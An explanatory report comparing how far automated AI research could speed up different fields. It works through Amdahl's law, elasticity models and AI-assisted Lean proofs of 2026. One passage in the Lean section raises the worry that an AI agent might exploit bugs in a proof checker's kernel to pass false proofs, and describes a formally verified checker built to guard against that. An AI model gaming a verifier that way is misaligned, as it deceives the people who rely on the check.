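# Which technologies would automated research speed up most? Physical bottlenecks compared across fields

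## The question and the terms it needs

Automated research is research in which AI systems do most of the cognitive work, such as choosing questions, designing tests and interpreting results. Many people who write about the future of AI expect it to speed up science and technology, but by different amounts in different fields. Progress in some fields is limited mainly by thinking, while in others it is held up by experiments, patients, factories or capital, so faster thinking would shorten only part of the delay.

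Two events of November 2026 show how much fields can differ. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A computer can check an ordinary Lean proof in minutes, but this one needed 21 hours to build on a powerful cloud machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. On 25 November Anthropic researchers posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that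 six proof checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

In the same week, researchers at a conference in Boston presented two years of results from a trial of diranersen, an experimental drug for early Alzheimer's disease. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that after 96 weeks, people on the 60-milligram dose had declined 38 percent less than people who started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on an 18-point scale. At week 76 they had declined 26 percent less. Researchers can measure whether a drug slows decline only as fast as untreated patients get worse, so this difference took nearly two years to appear, and further trials still have to confirm it.

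Prevention trials take longer. The brain changes of Alzheimer's begin 10 to 20 years before the symptoms, according to NeurologyLive's *Designing a Prevention Trial for Alzheimer Disease Using Lecanemab* (2025). The AHEAD 3-45 trial therefore gives the drug lecanemab to people who have no symptoms yet. Its main comparison is at 216 weeks of treatment, according to the trial listing at the University of California, San Francisco. The first participant enrolled in July 2020, and a copy of the registry record at Syfrah lists the last visit for the main result as December 2028. Treatment accounts for about half of those eight years, and enrolling everyone took the other half. Even if a chemist had the perfect molecule on the first day, it would still have taken the four years of treatment, and in practice all eight years, to find out that it worked.

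The eight-year wait is a bottleneck, meaning the input or step that limits the overall pace when everything else becomes fast or cheap. A test cycle is one round of proposing an idea, trying it and learning whether it worked. For the short Riemann proof, the trying and learning took an afternoon. Compression means fitting decades of technological progress into a few years. The speed-up factor is the old time to reach a result divided by the new time. Transformative AI is AI that can replace human researchers across most cognitive tasks, with large effects on the pace of technology. AI could automate research in one field well before it reaches that level in general.

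In this report, a technology arrives when it is first shown to work. Wide use may follow decades later or never. A technology may also exist before anyone can show that it works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in a footnote to a 2024 essay that scientists might double the human lifespan within a few years and not yet know that they had done it. By this definition, a treatment that did so would arrive only once someone had evidence that it worked.

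### From the order of technologies to their speed

Interest in how fast fields advance relative to one another grew out of an older debate about which powerful technologies should come first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some developers would evade a ban. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop and, perhaps, in what order. He coined the term "differential technological development" for a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should be developed ahead of biological weapons.

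Bostrom's main example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) was nanotechnology, meaning a machine that builds a wide range of objects to atomic precision. Such a machine might also build destructive devices that copy themselves. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, to come before nanotechnology. He argued that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its dangers unaided and then face those of superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could help with nanotechnology.

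Some simple algebra, which is not Bostrom's, shows when superintelligence should come first. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, *n* the chance that nanotechnology does if people face it alone, and *m* the chance that nanotechnology does if a friendly superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) if nanotechnology comes first and (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) if superintelligence does. Both expressions contain (1 − *s*), so superintelligence should come first whenever *m* is smaller than *n*. But this assumes that *s* is the same in both orders. If extra years of preparation would make superintelligence safer, the conclusion can reverse.

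The other assumption, that *m* is smaller than *n*, is also disputable. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, notes that a superintelligence which helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. Nielsen also doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones. Many analysts of the American missile shield programme of the 1980s thought this apparently defensive technology would make a first strike more tempting, because the country behind the shield would have less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen suspects that fashion affects these judgements too. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about superintelligence, and by 2024 it was the other way round.

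In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including molecular manufacturing, space travel, an end to ageing and the copying of human minds into computers. He called this a "telescoping of the future" in an interview with Vikas Shah, and later writers have taken the claim much further. Such rapid progress may not require superintelligence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from AI that can stand in for human researchers and argue that it would probably compress a century of progress into a decade. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to gain most, because reasoning and simulation can do much of the research in those fields, and particle physics and drug development to gain less.

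The order in which technologies arrive can still matter when they arrive at nearly the same time. Suppose that at today's pace a protective technology is 10 years away and the danger it guards against is 30 years away. If both speed up tenfold, they arrive after 1 year and 3 years, so the order holds, but the time to prepare shrinks from 20 years to 2. Now suppose that the protective technology needs human trials and speeds up only twofold, while the dangerous one needs mostly computation and speeds up tenfold. The danger then arrives after 3 years and the protection after 5. The order flips when the danger's speed-up factor divided by the protection's (here 10/2 = 5) is greater than the danger's original wait divided by the protection's (here 30/10 = 3). Even an accurate forecast of the average pace of technology would not show this change in order.

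Human deliberation is also slow, and few expect it to speed up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They argue that some hard decisions would come before trustworthy superintelligent advice was available, so it is useful to know in advance which technologies are likely to arrive early.

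Little work of that kind exists. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI says that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI systems might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes defining one technology concretely, stating what the AI workers can do and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need. It could name only one public example of such an estimate with explicit assumptions about AI. It considers measures such as economic growth a poor substitute, because a hundredfold rise in world output would not show whether anyone had learned to upload a brain.

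### What limits a field when intelligence is plentiful

In October 2024 Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* borrowed an idea from economics that helps with such estimates. The marginal return to labour, land or capital is how much more one gets from an extra unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. In Amodei's example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and gains little from new pilots once it has run out of planes. The marginal return to intelligence is likewise how much more one gets from extra thinking while the other inputs stay fixed, and it can be high for one task and close to zero for another.

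In the essay, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Such a system would count as transformative AI if it changed technology as much as Amodei expects. He thinks its effect would vary by field, depending on five factors that limit what intelligence can do. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that real-world limits would leave it with almost nothing to add.

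The speed of the outside world comes first on the list. Processes in cells and laboratory animals happen at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the result of the last. More incubators would let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but wouldn't remove the wait between dependent ones.

Some questions stay open because there isn't enough data to answer them. Without a blood test, a doctor may be unable to distinguish two illnesses with the same symptoms, and a smarter doctor may do no better. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. More intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

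Intrinsic complexity is a different obstacle, because more data helps only a little. In the opening shot of a game of pool, every collision magnifies any error in the aim, so nobody can predict where the balls will end up. Amodei's example is the motion of three bodies under gravity. In chaotic systems like these, errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at each step, measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately extends useful prediction by only about ten steps, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

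Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. A builder can finish the drawings for a house in a week and then wait months for planning permission. Amodei mentions the legal requirements on clinical trials, and says regulation or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Not all of these constraints are wasteful, and he assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect the law and avoid harming people even when that slowed its work.

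Physical laws are the last factor. Amodei's example is that pudding does not unstir. Likewise, nothing travels faster than light, and a computation needs some minimum energy for each bit it erases.

Physical laws are fixed, but the other limits may loosen over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or redesign clinical trials to need fewer people. Amodei therefore expects intelligence to be heavily constrained at first and then increasingly able to work around the constraints. The key question, he says, is how fast this happens and in what order. In his view, using AI to build better AI would not change this much, because the remaining limits don't come from a lack of intelligence.

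Amodei calls the list a guess, then uses it to make an optimistic forecast about biology. Its entries overlap, and Amodei acknowledges that slow experiments, poor data and complexity are all related in biology. A more serious problem is that the list has no separate entry for capital, although the air force in the opening example is short of planes. MacAskill and Moorhouse do include capital, giving laboratory equipment and pilot plants as examples. Capital may be the most important limit in fields where researchers have to build a factory before they can learn anything.

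### Eight cases

The fields most often at issue in this debate fall into eight cases:

- mathematics, where a computer can check a proof
- software and AI research
- chips, data centres and power plants
- protein structure, weather and other fields that already have large datasets
- new materials
- biology and medicine
- robots and factories that build more of themselves
- molecular manufacturing, the mature form of the nanotechnology that worried Bostrom, together with brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain as software

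Comparing the fields requires the same few facts about each. The first is what counts as a result, because a field can be quick by a loose standard and slow by a strict one. A new drug candidate could count as a result, for example, but a patient needs a drug that works. The second is the length of one test, which captures Amodei's speed of the outside world. The others are the data a field needs and the approvals it must obtain, which correspond to two more of his five factors, and its needs for equipment and construction, which account for capital, a factor his list omits.

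## How a physical bottleneck limits a speed-up

However fast AI systems think, they can save only the time that research now spends on work they can do. Amdahl's law puts a number on this limit. The computer designer Gene Amdahl set out the idea in 1967 to show why adding processors to a computer helps less and less: some steps in a program must wait for earlier ones, and more processors do nothing to shorten them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to people working with AI agents. For research, let *f* be the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and *S* the factor by which it speeds up that share. Then:

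speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*)

The term 1 − *f* is the time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up, and *f*/*S* is the time the rest now takes, both as fractions of the original total. Karthik Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* gives the example of AI that does 40 percent of the work 90 times faster. The whole project then goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 1.67, because *f*/*S* was already close to zero. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *S* becomes.

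Duraisamy also guesses at the shares for whole fields. In pure mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds, maybe 90 percent of what slows people down is thinking and routine work, so even perfect AI could speed up the field by at most 1/0.1, or 10x. In commercial aviation the share is perhaps 30 percent, because engineers must also build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. The limit there is 1/0.7, or about 1.4x.

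Nobody has measured these shares. Duraisamy offers them as illustrations and warns that they could change as AI improves. An error matters far more when the share is high. Raising the share for mathematics from 90 to 99 percent lifts the ceiling from 10x to 100x, while raising the share for aviation from 30 to 39 percent lifts it only from 1.4x to 1.6x. The share also depends on what counts as a result. Duraisamy's list for aviation includes retraining pilots and replacing fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. These delay the wide use of a new aircraft but not its first flight, so AI could address a larger share of the time if the result is one working aircraft.

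### Where a project's time goes

Amdahl's law lumps together everything that AI cannot speed up. It is more useful to split a project's duration into parts:

project time = thinking time + (number of test cycles × length of a cycle) + construction time + approval time

MedUni Vienna's *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* describes a similar split in biology between "compressible" time, spent reading the literature, analysing data and writing papers, and "non-compressible" time, spent waiting for cells to divide or a disease to progress. But AI can also shorten some of the physical part by helping researchers run fewer test cycles, make each cycle shorter, or run several at once.

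The table shows an imaginary ten-year project with three years of thinking, 12 test cycles of four months each, two years of construction and one year of approval. Each row includes the savings from the rows above it.

| Change | Thinking | Testing | Construction and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 4 years | 3 years | 10 years | 1x |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years | 1.4x |
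| 6 cycles instead of 12 | 0 | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 2x |
| 2 months per cycle instead of 4 | 0 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 2.5x |
| 2 cycles at a time | 0 | 6 months | 3 years | 3.5 years | 2.9x |

Thinking takes 30 percent of the time here, as in the guess for aviation, so instant thinking gives the same 1.4x speed-up. Better testing then doubles the speed-up. In the last row, construction and approval take three of the remaining three and a half years, so eliminating testing entirely would raise the total speed-up only to 3.3x.

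Researchers need fewer cycles when they can predict which ideas will fail, or when one well-designed experiment settles a question that used to take three. They can shorten a cycle by testing at a smaller scale, using robots overnight, or measuring an early sign of success instead of the final outcome. The early sign has to predict the final outcome, and checking that it does takes a long study. Some waits have no obvious remedy. Amodei mentions animal experiments that take months and human studies that take years.

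Running cycles in parallel saves time only when the tests are independent. To run a chain of dependent experiments at once, a laboratory would have to carry out every possible follow-up in advance. A chain of ten experiments with two possible outcomes each would require 1,023 experiments instead of ten.

Running tests in parallel cannot shorten a single long observation. Suppose a trial measures how many patients are alive five years after treatment. Recruiting ten times as many patients makes the result more precise, and running ten trials at once produces ten results, but each result still takes five years. A larger trial can sometimes finish early if researchers are counting events such as heart attacks, because a larger group has more of them each year. But a trial that ends early cannot reveal a side effect that appears only in the fifth year.

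Parallel work raises the number of results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law, under which extra workers can get through more problems in the same time even if they can't finish one fixed problem much sooner. Amodei thinks that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. A field might then produce ten times as many treatments a year, but each would take as long as before, so the first would not reach patients much earlier.

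It is hard to tell from the length of a delay how much of it was time researchers needed to think. The gene-editing technique CRISPR comes from a natural defence system in bacteria. Scientists first noticed the system's repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei argues that more capable researchers could have realised this years earlier. Other delays are administrative but still hard for AI to shorten. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists legal negotiations between universities, approvals for access to genomic data, hiring, visas and peer review, and judges that AI currently improves almost none of them.

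The formula also assumes that each part begins when the previous one ends. Companies often overlap them, for example by building a factory while a trial is still running. In that case, finishing the factory a year early saves no time overall if the trial takes longer than the construction.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

The project formula needs a plan with a known number of tests. For a whole field, economists use a production function, which gives the output that a set of inputs can produce. Let T be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experiments, and set both to 1 at today's level. The constant-elasticity function with equal weights on the two inputs is:

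progress = (½Tʳ + ½Eʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. It is the percentage by which researchers cut their ratio of experiments to thinking when experiments become 1 percent more expensive relative to thinking. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of experiments caps what more thinking can achieve.

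The cap is the level that progress approaches as T grows without limit while E stays at 1. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so Tʳ shrinks to zero and progress approaches 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The cap is 2x for σ = 0.5, where the power is 1, and 16x for σ = 0.8, where the power is 4. If σ is above 1, r is positive, so Tʳ grows without limit and there is no cap. If σ is exactly 1, the function becomes the square root of T times the square root of E, which also has no cap.

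| Elasticity σ | Speed-up from 100 times as much thinking | Speed-up from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 5x |
| 0.8 | 5.3x | 16x |
| 0.9 | 7.5x | 512x |
| 1 | 10x | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30x | no ceiling |

Even when the ceiling on a speed-up is high, approaching it can take far more thinking. At an elasticity of 0.8, reaching even 8x takes about 780 times as much thinking. At an elasticity of 0.5, the function is Amdahl's law with *f* equal to one half. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a system's parts as a harmonic mean, an average that the slowest parts dominate.

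Estimates of the elasticity vary widely. Jones relies on a study he published with Ahmadpoor in 2019, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and implies a value of about 0.5 for the median field. But that study compared combinations of people, not of people and machines. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) did look at equipment in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, and found an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and researchers in American data from 1968 to 2019. With equal weights, that puts the ceiling between 5x and 16x. They measured output mainly by patent applications, which track progress only loosely.

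*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the economy at large, which implies a maximum speed-up of anywhere from under 2x to about 100x. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity between compute and research labour at AI companies. It gets either 2.58 or roughly zero from a single dataset, depending on how experiments are counted.

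People who agree about almost everything except the elasticity can therefore reach very different forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of American research spending. A hundred times as much thinking then multiplies research effort by 25, but by only 3.3 if the elasticity is 0.5 instead. Jones uses nearly the same labour share, about two thirds, but mostly uses an elasticity of 0.5, and he is much less optimistic.

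In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that existing estimates tell us much about automated research. Economists often base them on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while AI could increase the amount of thinking many thousands of times. The data also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Davidson is writing about AI research, where experiments run on computers, and thinks a ceiling below 10x is implausible there. Some of these objections apply to physical fields too, but chemists have fewer ways to shrink an experiment or stop it early.

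Jones has a good reason to expect strong bottlenecks. Computers have already made some research tasks enormously faster. A matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand takes a minute by machine, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is strong evidence that speeding up a narrow set of tasks achieves little, but weaker evidence about AI that could do most of the thinking, including choosing experiments.

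The elasticity is close to zero for a single test of fixed length, since no amount of thinking makes a five-year follow-up end sooner. It is higher across a whole field because researchers can choose other tests, but how much higher is very uncertain from existing estimates.

### Shares that change

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed split between the work that gets faster and the work that does not. Research budgets are more flexible. If AI automates 90 percent of tasks and makes them almost free, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 10x. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that it could reach 100x, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, if everyone who did the automated tasks moves to the remaining 10 percent, which then get ten times as much effort. This larger speed-up is possible only where more effort makes the remaining tasks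 go faster. In a clinical trial, for example, extra staff can speed up patient recruitment but not the progression of the disease.

Jones's calculations allow for this movement of money. In one example, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, and those machines become infinitely productive. Progress then speeds up by 2.25x, compared with 1.5x if the money is not moved. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, the speed-up falls to 1.44x. The gains are much larger when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If every machine task is infinitely productive, automating a quarter of the human tasks gives a speed-up of at most 4x, and automating 90 percent gives at most 225x. These figures are for the initial jump in the pace of research. Later progress may slow as researchers use up the easier ideas.

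The share of tasks that AI can do is also likely to grow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this for the thinking part of AI research. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling in this model is 4x when AI can do half of the tasks and 100x when it can do 90 percent. Reaching the ceiling takes enough computing power to do all those tasks well, and a fixed supply of computers is spread over more tasks as AI's share grows.

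Even the measured elasticity can change. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows, in an economy-wide model, that capital replaces labour more easily when firms can respond by automating more tasks. New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comment that computing transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research.

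A new instrument or method can remove a slow step. According to Duraisamy, working out the structure of a single protein used to take a whole doctorate, and the AI system AlphaFold can now predict one in seconds. In the imaginary ten-year project, a simulation reliable enough to replace all 12 test cycles would save four years. Such a method may depend on decades of slow work. Duraisamy guesses that the data behind AlphaFold took 100,000 years of doctoral research to collect. The other slow steps also remain. Chemists who know a protein's structure still have to find a compound that acts on it and test that compound in cells, animals and people, and Jones thinks AlphaFold alone has not made drug design much faster overall.

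## Mathematics and machine-checked proof

Mathematicians can prove a theorem without a laboratory, patients or a factory, and no regulator has to approve it. Their equipment is computers, and their data are existing definitions and theorems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It had not yet recognised the new proof when Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) appeared, but this delays only the prize.

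Checking proofs used to be slow. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of study, referees were only 99 percent certain it was right. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof so that a computer could check it, and they finished in 2014. AI can now do this kind of rewriting in hours or days. That gives mathematics an almost perfect verifier, a quick and reliable way to check whether a result is right.

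### From a statement to a checked proof

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool to prove that computer code is correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Mathematicians adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs. Mathlib now has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and much of what graduate students learn, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026).

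Work on a formal proof starts with a statement in Lean's language. Here is a complete example, which proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the statement is that if *a* and *b* are each twice some number, then *a* + *b* is twice some number *n*.

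A person or an AI system then proposes a proof, here the last three lines. The proof takes numbers *k* and *m* such that *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, and uses *k* + *m* as the required *n*. The final line substitutes these values and applies the rule that 2(*k* + *m*) = 2*k* + 2*m*.

Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks. If the last line had *k* × *m* instead of *k* + *m*, the two sides would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

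Developers can also train AI on the proof checker's verdicts. A model attempts many problems and the developers reward it for each proof that passes, so nobody has to mark the answers. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) described a system that had learned to prove some high-school competition problems in Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also learned from Lean's verdicts, contributed to a silver-medal-standard result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. By January 2026, people working with AI had produced Lean proofs for some open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to a timeline from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

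All this depends on the kernel being correct. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people discovered several in quick succession in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some began to worry that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent attempt this unless asked to. Breitner, who works on Lean, nevertheless wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

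According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checker Con-leche accepted the 17-million-line proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, while an older checker took 28 minutes on 80 threads. Both started from an exported copy of the proof, so these times exclude the many hours of compiling that came first.

Quick checks also help in the middle of a project. Taylor describes papers on differential equations that run over 100 pages and divide into five or six nearly independent parts. All the parts must fit together at the end, so an early mistake can ruin months of work. Taylor has Lean check each part along the way, so less work is lost if a risky idea fails.

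### The record of 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, reports that an unreleased model solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. One result was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's public prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument in Lean.

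A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took a much larger effort. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down in finite time. In September OpenAI proved that it can, using 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). According to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, and putting it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

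Dividing 90 years by 88 hours gives a speed-up factor of about 9,000, which is far too high. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year, with help from AI models, and were building on other mathematicians' approach. OpenAI launched its agents after hearing rumours that two of the famous problems had been solved, and knowing that a problem can be solved is a great help. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts that the pair had typed into its tools, and reports getting no answer. Measured against the pair's year of work, the factor would be about 100, but the agents may have had a head start.

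OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence, because the company also said how many problems it had tried. An unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family stands for one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

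About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points on a single vertical line in the complex plane. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The rewritten proof is about 220 times shorter than the original.

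Two more results came on 2 December. Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A square matrix of complex numbers always maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum mechanics, similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude's counterexample is an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

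On the same day, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of 1980s predictions about the statistics of class groups. These groups measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in number systems larger than the whole numbers. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents, and a computer checked the main theorems, as Radar Digital reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

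If a result means a checked proof, AI did nearly all the work in several of these cases, including the translation into Lean. By that standard, Duraisamy's guess that AI could speed up 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics, which would limit the overall speedup to 10x, looks too low. The remaining limit is the difficulty of the problems. About nine in ten of the problems in OpenAI's October batch went unsolved, although the model had no experiments to wait for. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who writes on the blog Computational Complexity, doesn't expect P versus NP, the best-known open question in the field, to be resolved soon, because the usual tools won't work on it.

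### What still takes time

Stating the right theorem is harder than it looks. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove that version would soon discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, a theorem that accidentally assumed a natural number smaller than zero would be easy to prove but uninformative, because no such number exists and anything follows from assuming one.

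The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement takes a few lines and was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities copied the statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

Other theorems take far more preparation to state formally. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions behind its statement take about 5,600 lines, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system was able to prove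 it.

The formal theorem may also differ from the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume that it did.

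People can do some of this work in advance. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,615 problem statements in Lean, of which 1,029 are open conjectures. Learning to read such statements does not take long. Taylor needed roughly ten hours of classes, and formalised two joint papers within a month of starting to use AI for it in early 2026. For most theorems, checking the statement probably adds hours or weeks to a project, but it could take much longer for theorems that rest on thousands of lines of new definitions.

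Human understanding takes longer still. The Riemann proof arrived as code with no paper to explain it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven specialists in formal proof, calls OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes argument mostly incomprehensible, though it expresses little doubt that the argument is correct. It also sees little lasting value in the 13 million lines of Lean that Claude wrote in 11 days to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, because nobody doubted the theorem and hardly anyone will reuse the code. Another team tried to tidy an AI-written formal proof about sphere packing and found it easier to discard the code and start again.

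This matters for speed because mathematicians build on the ideas in a proof more than on a certificate that it is correct. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Avigad and colleagues consider it one of the well-handled releases, and mathematicians soon used it to make progress on other problems, including a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Perhaps AI systems could build on one another's proofs without waiting for people to understand them. The systems would still benefit from a library with well-chosen definitions, and people who didn't understand the results would struggle to notice which ones were useful elsewhere.

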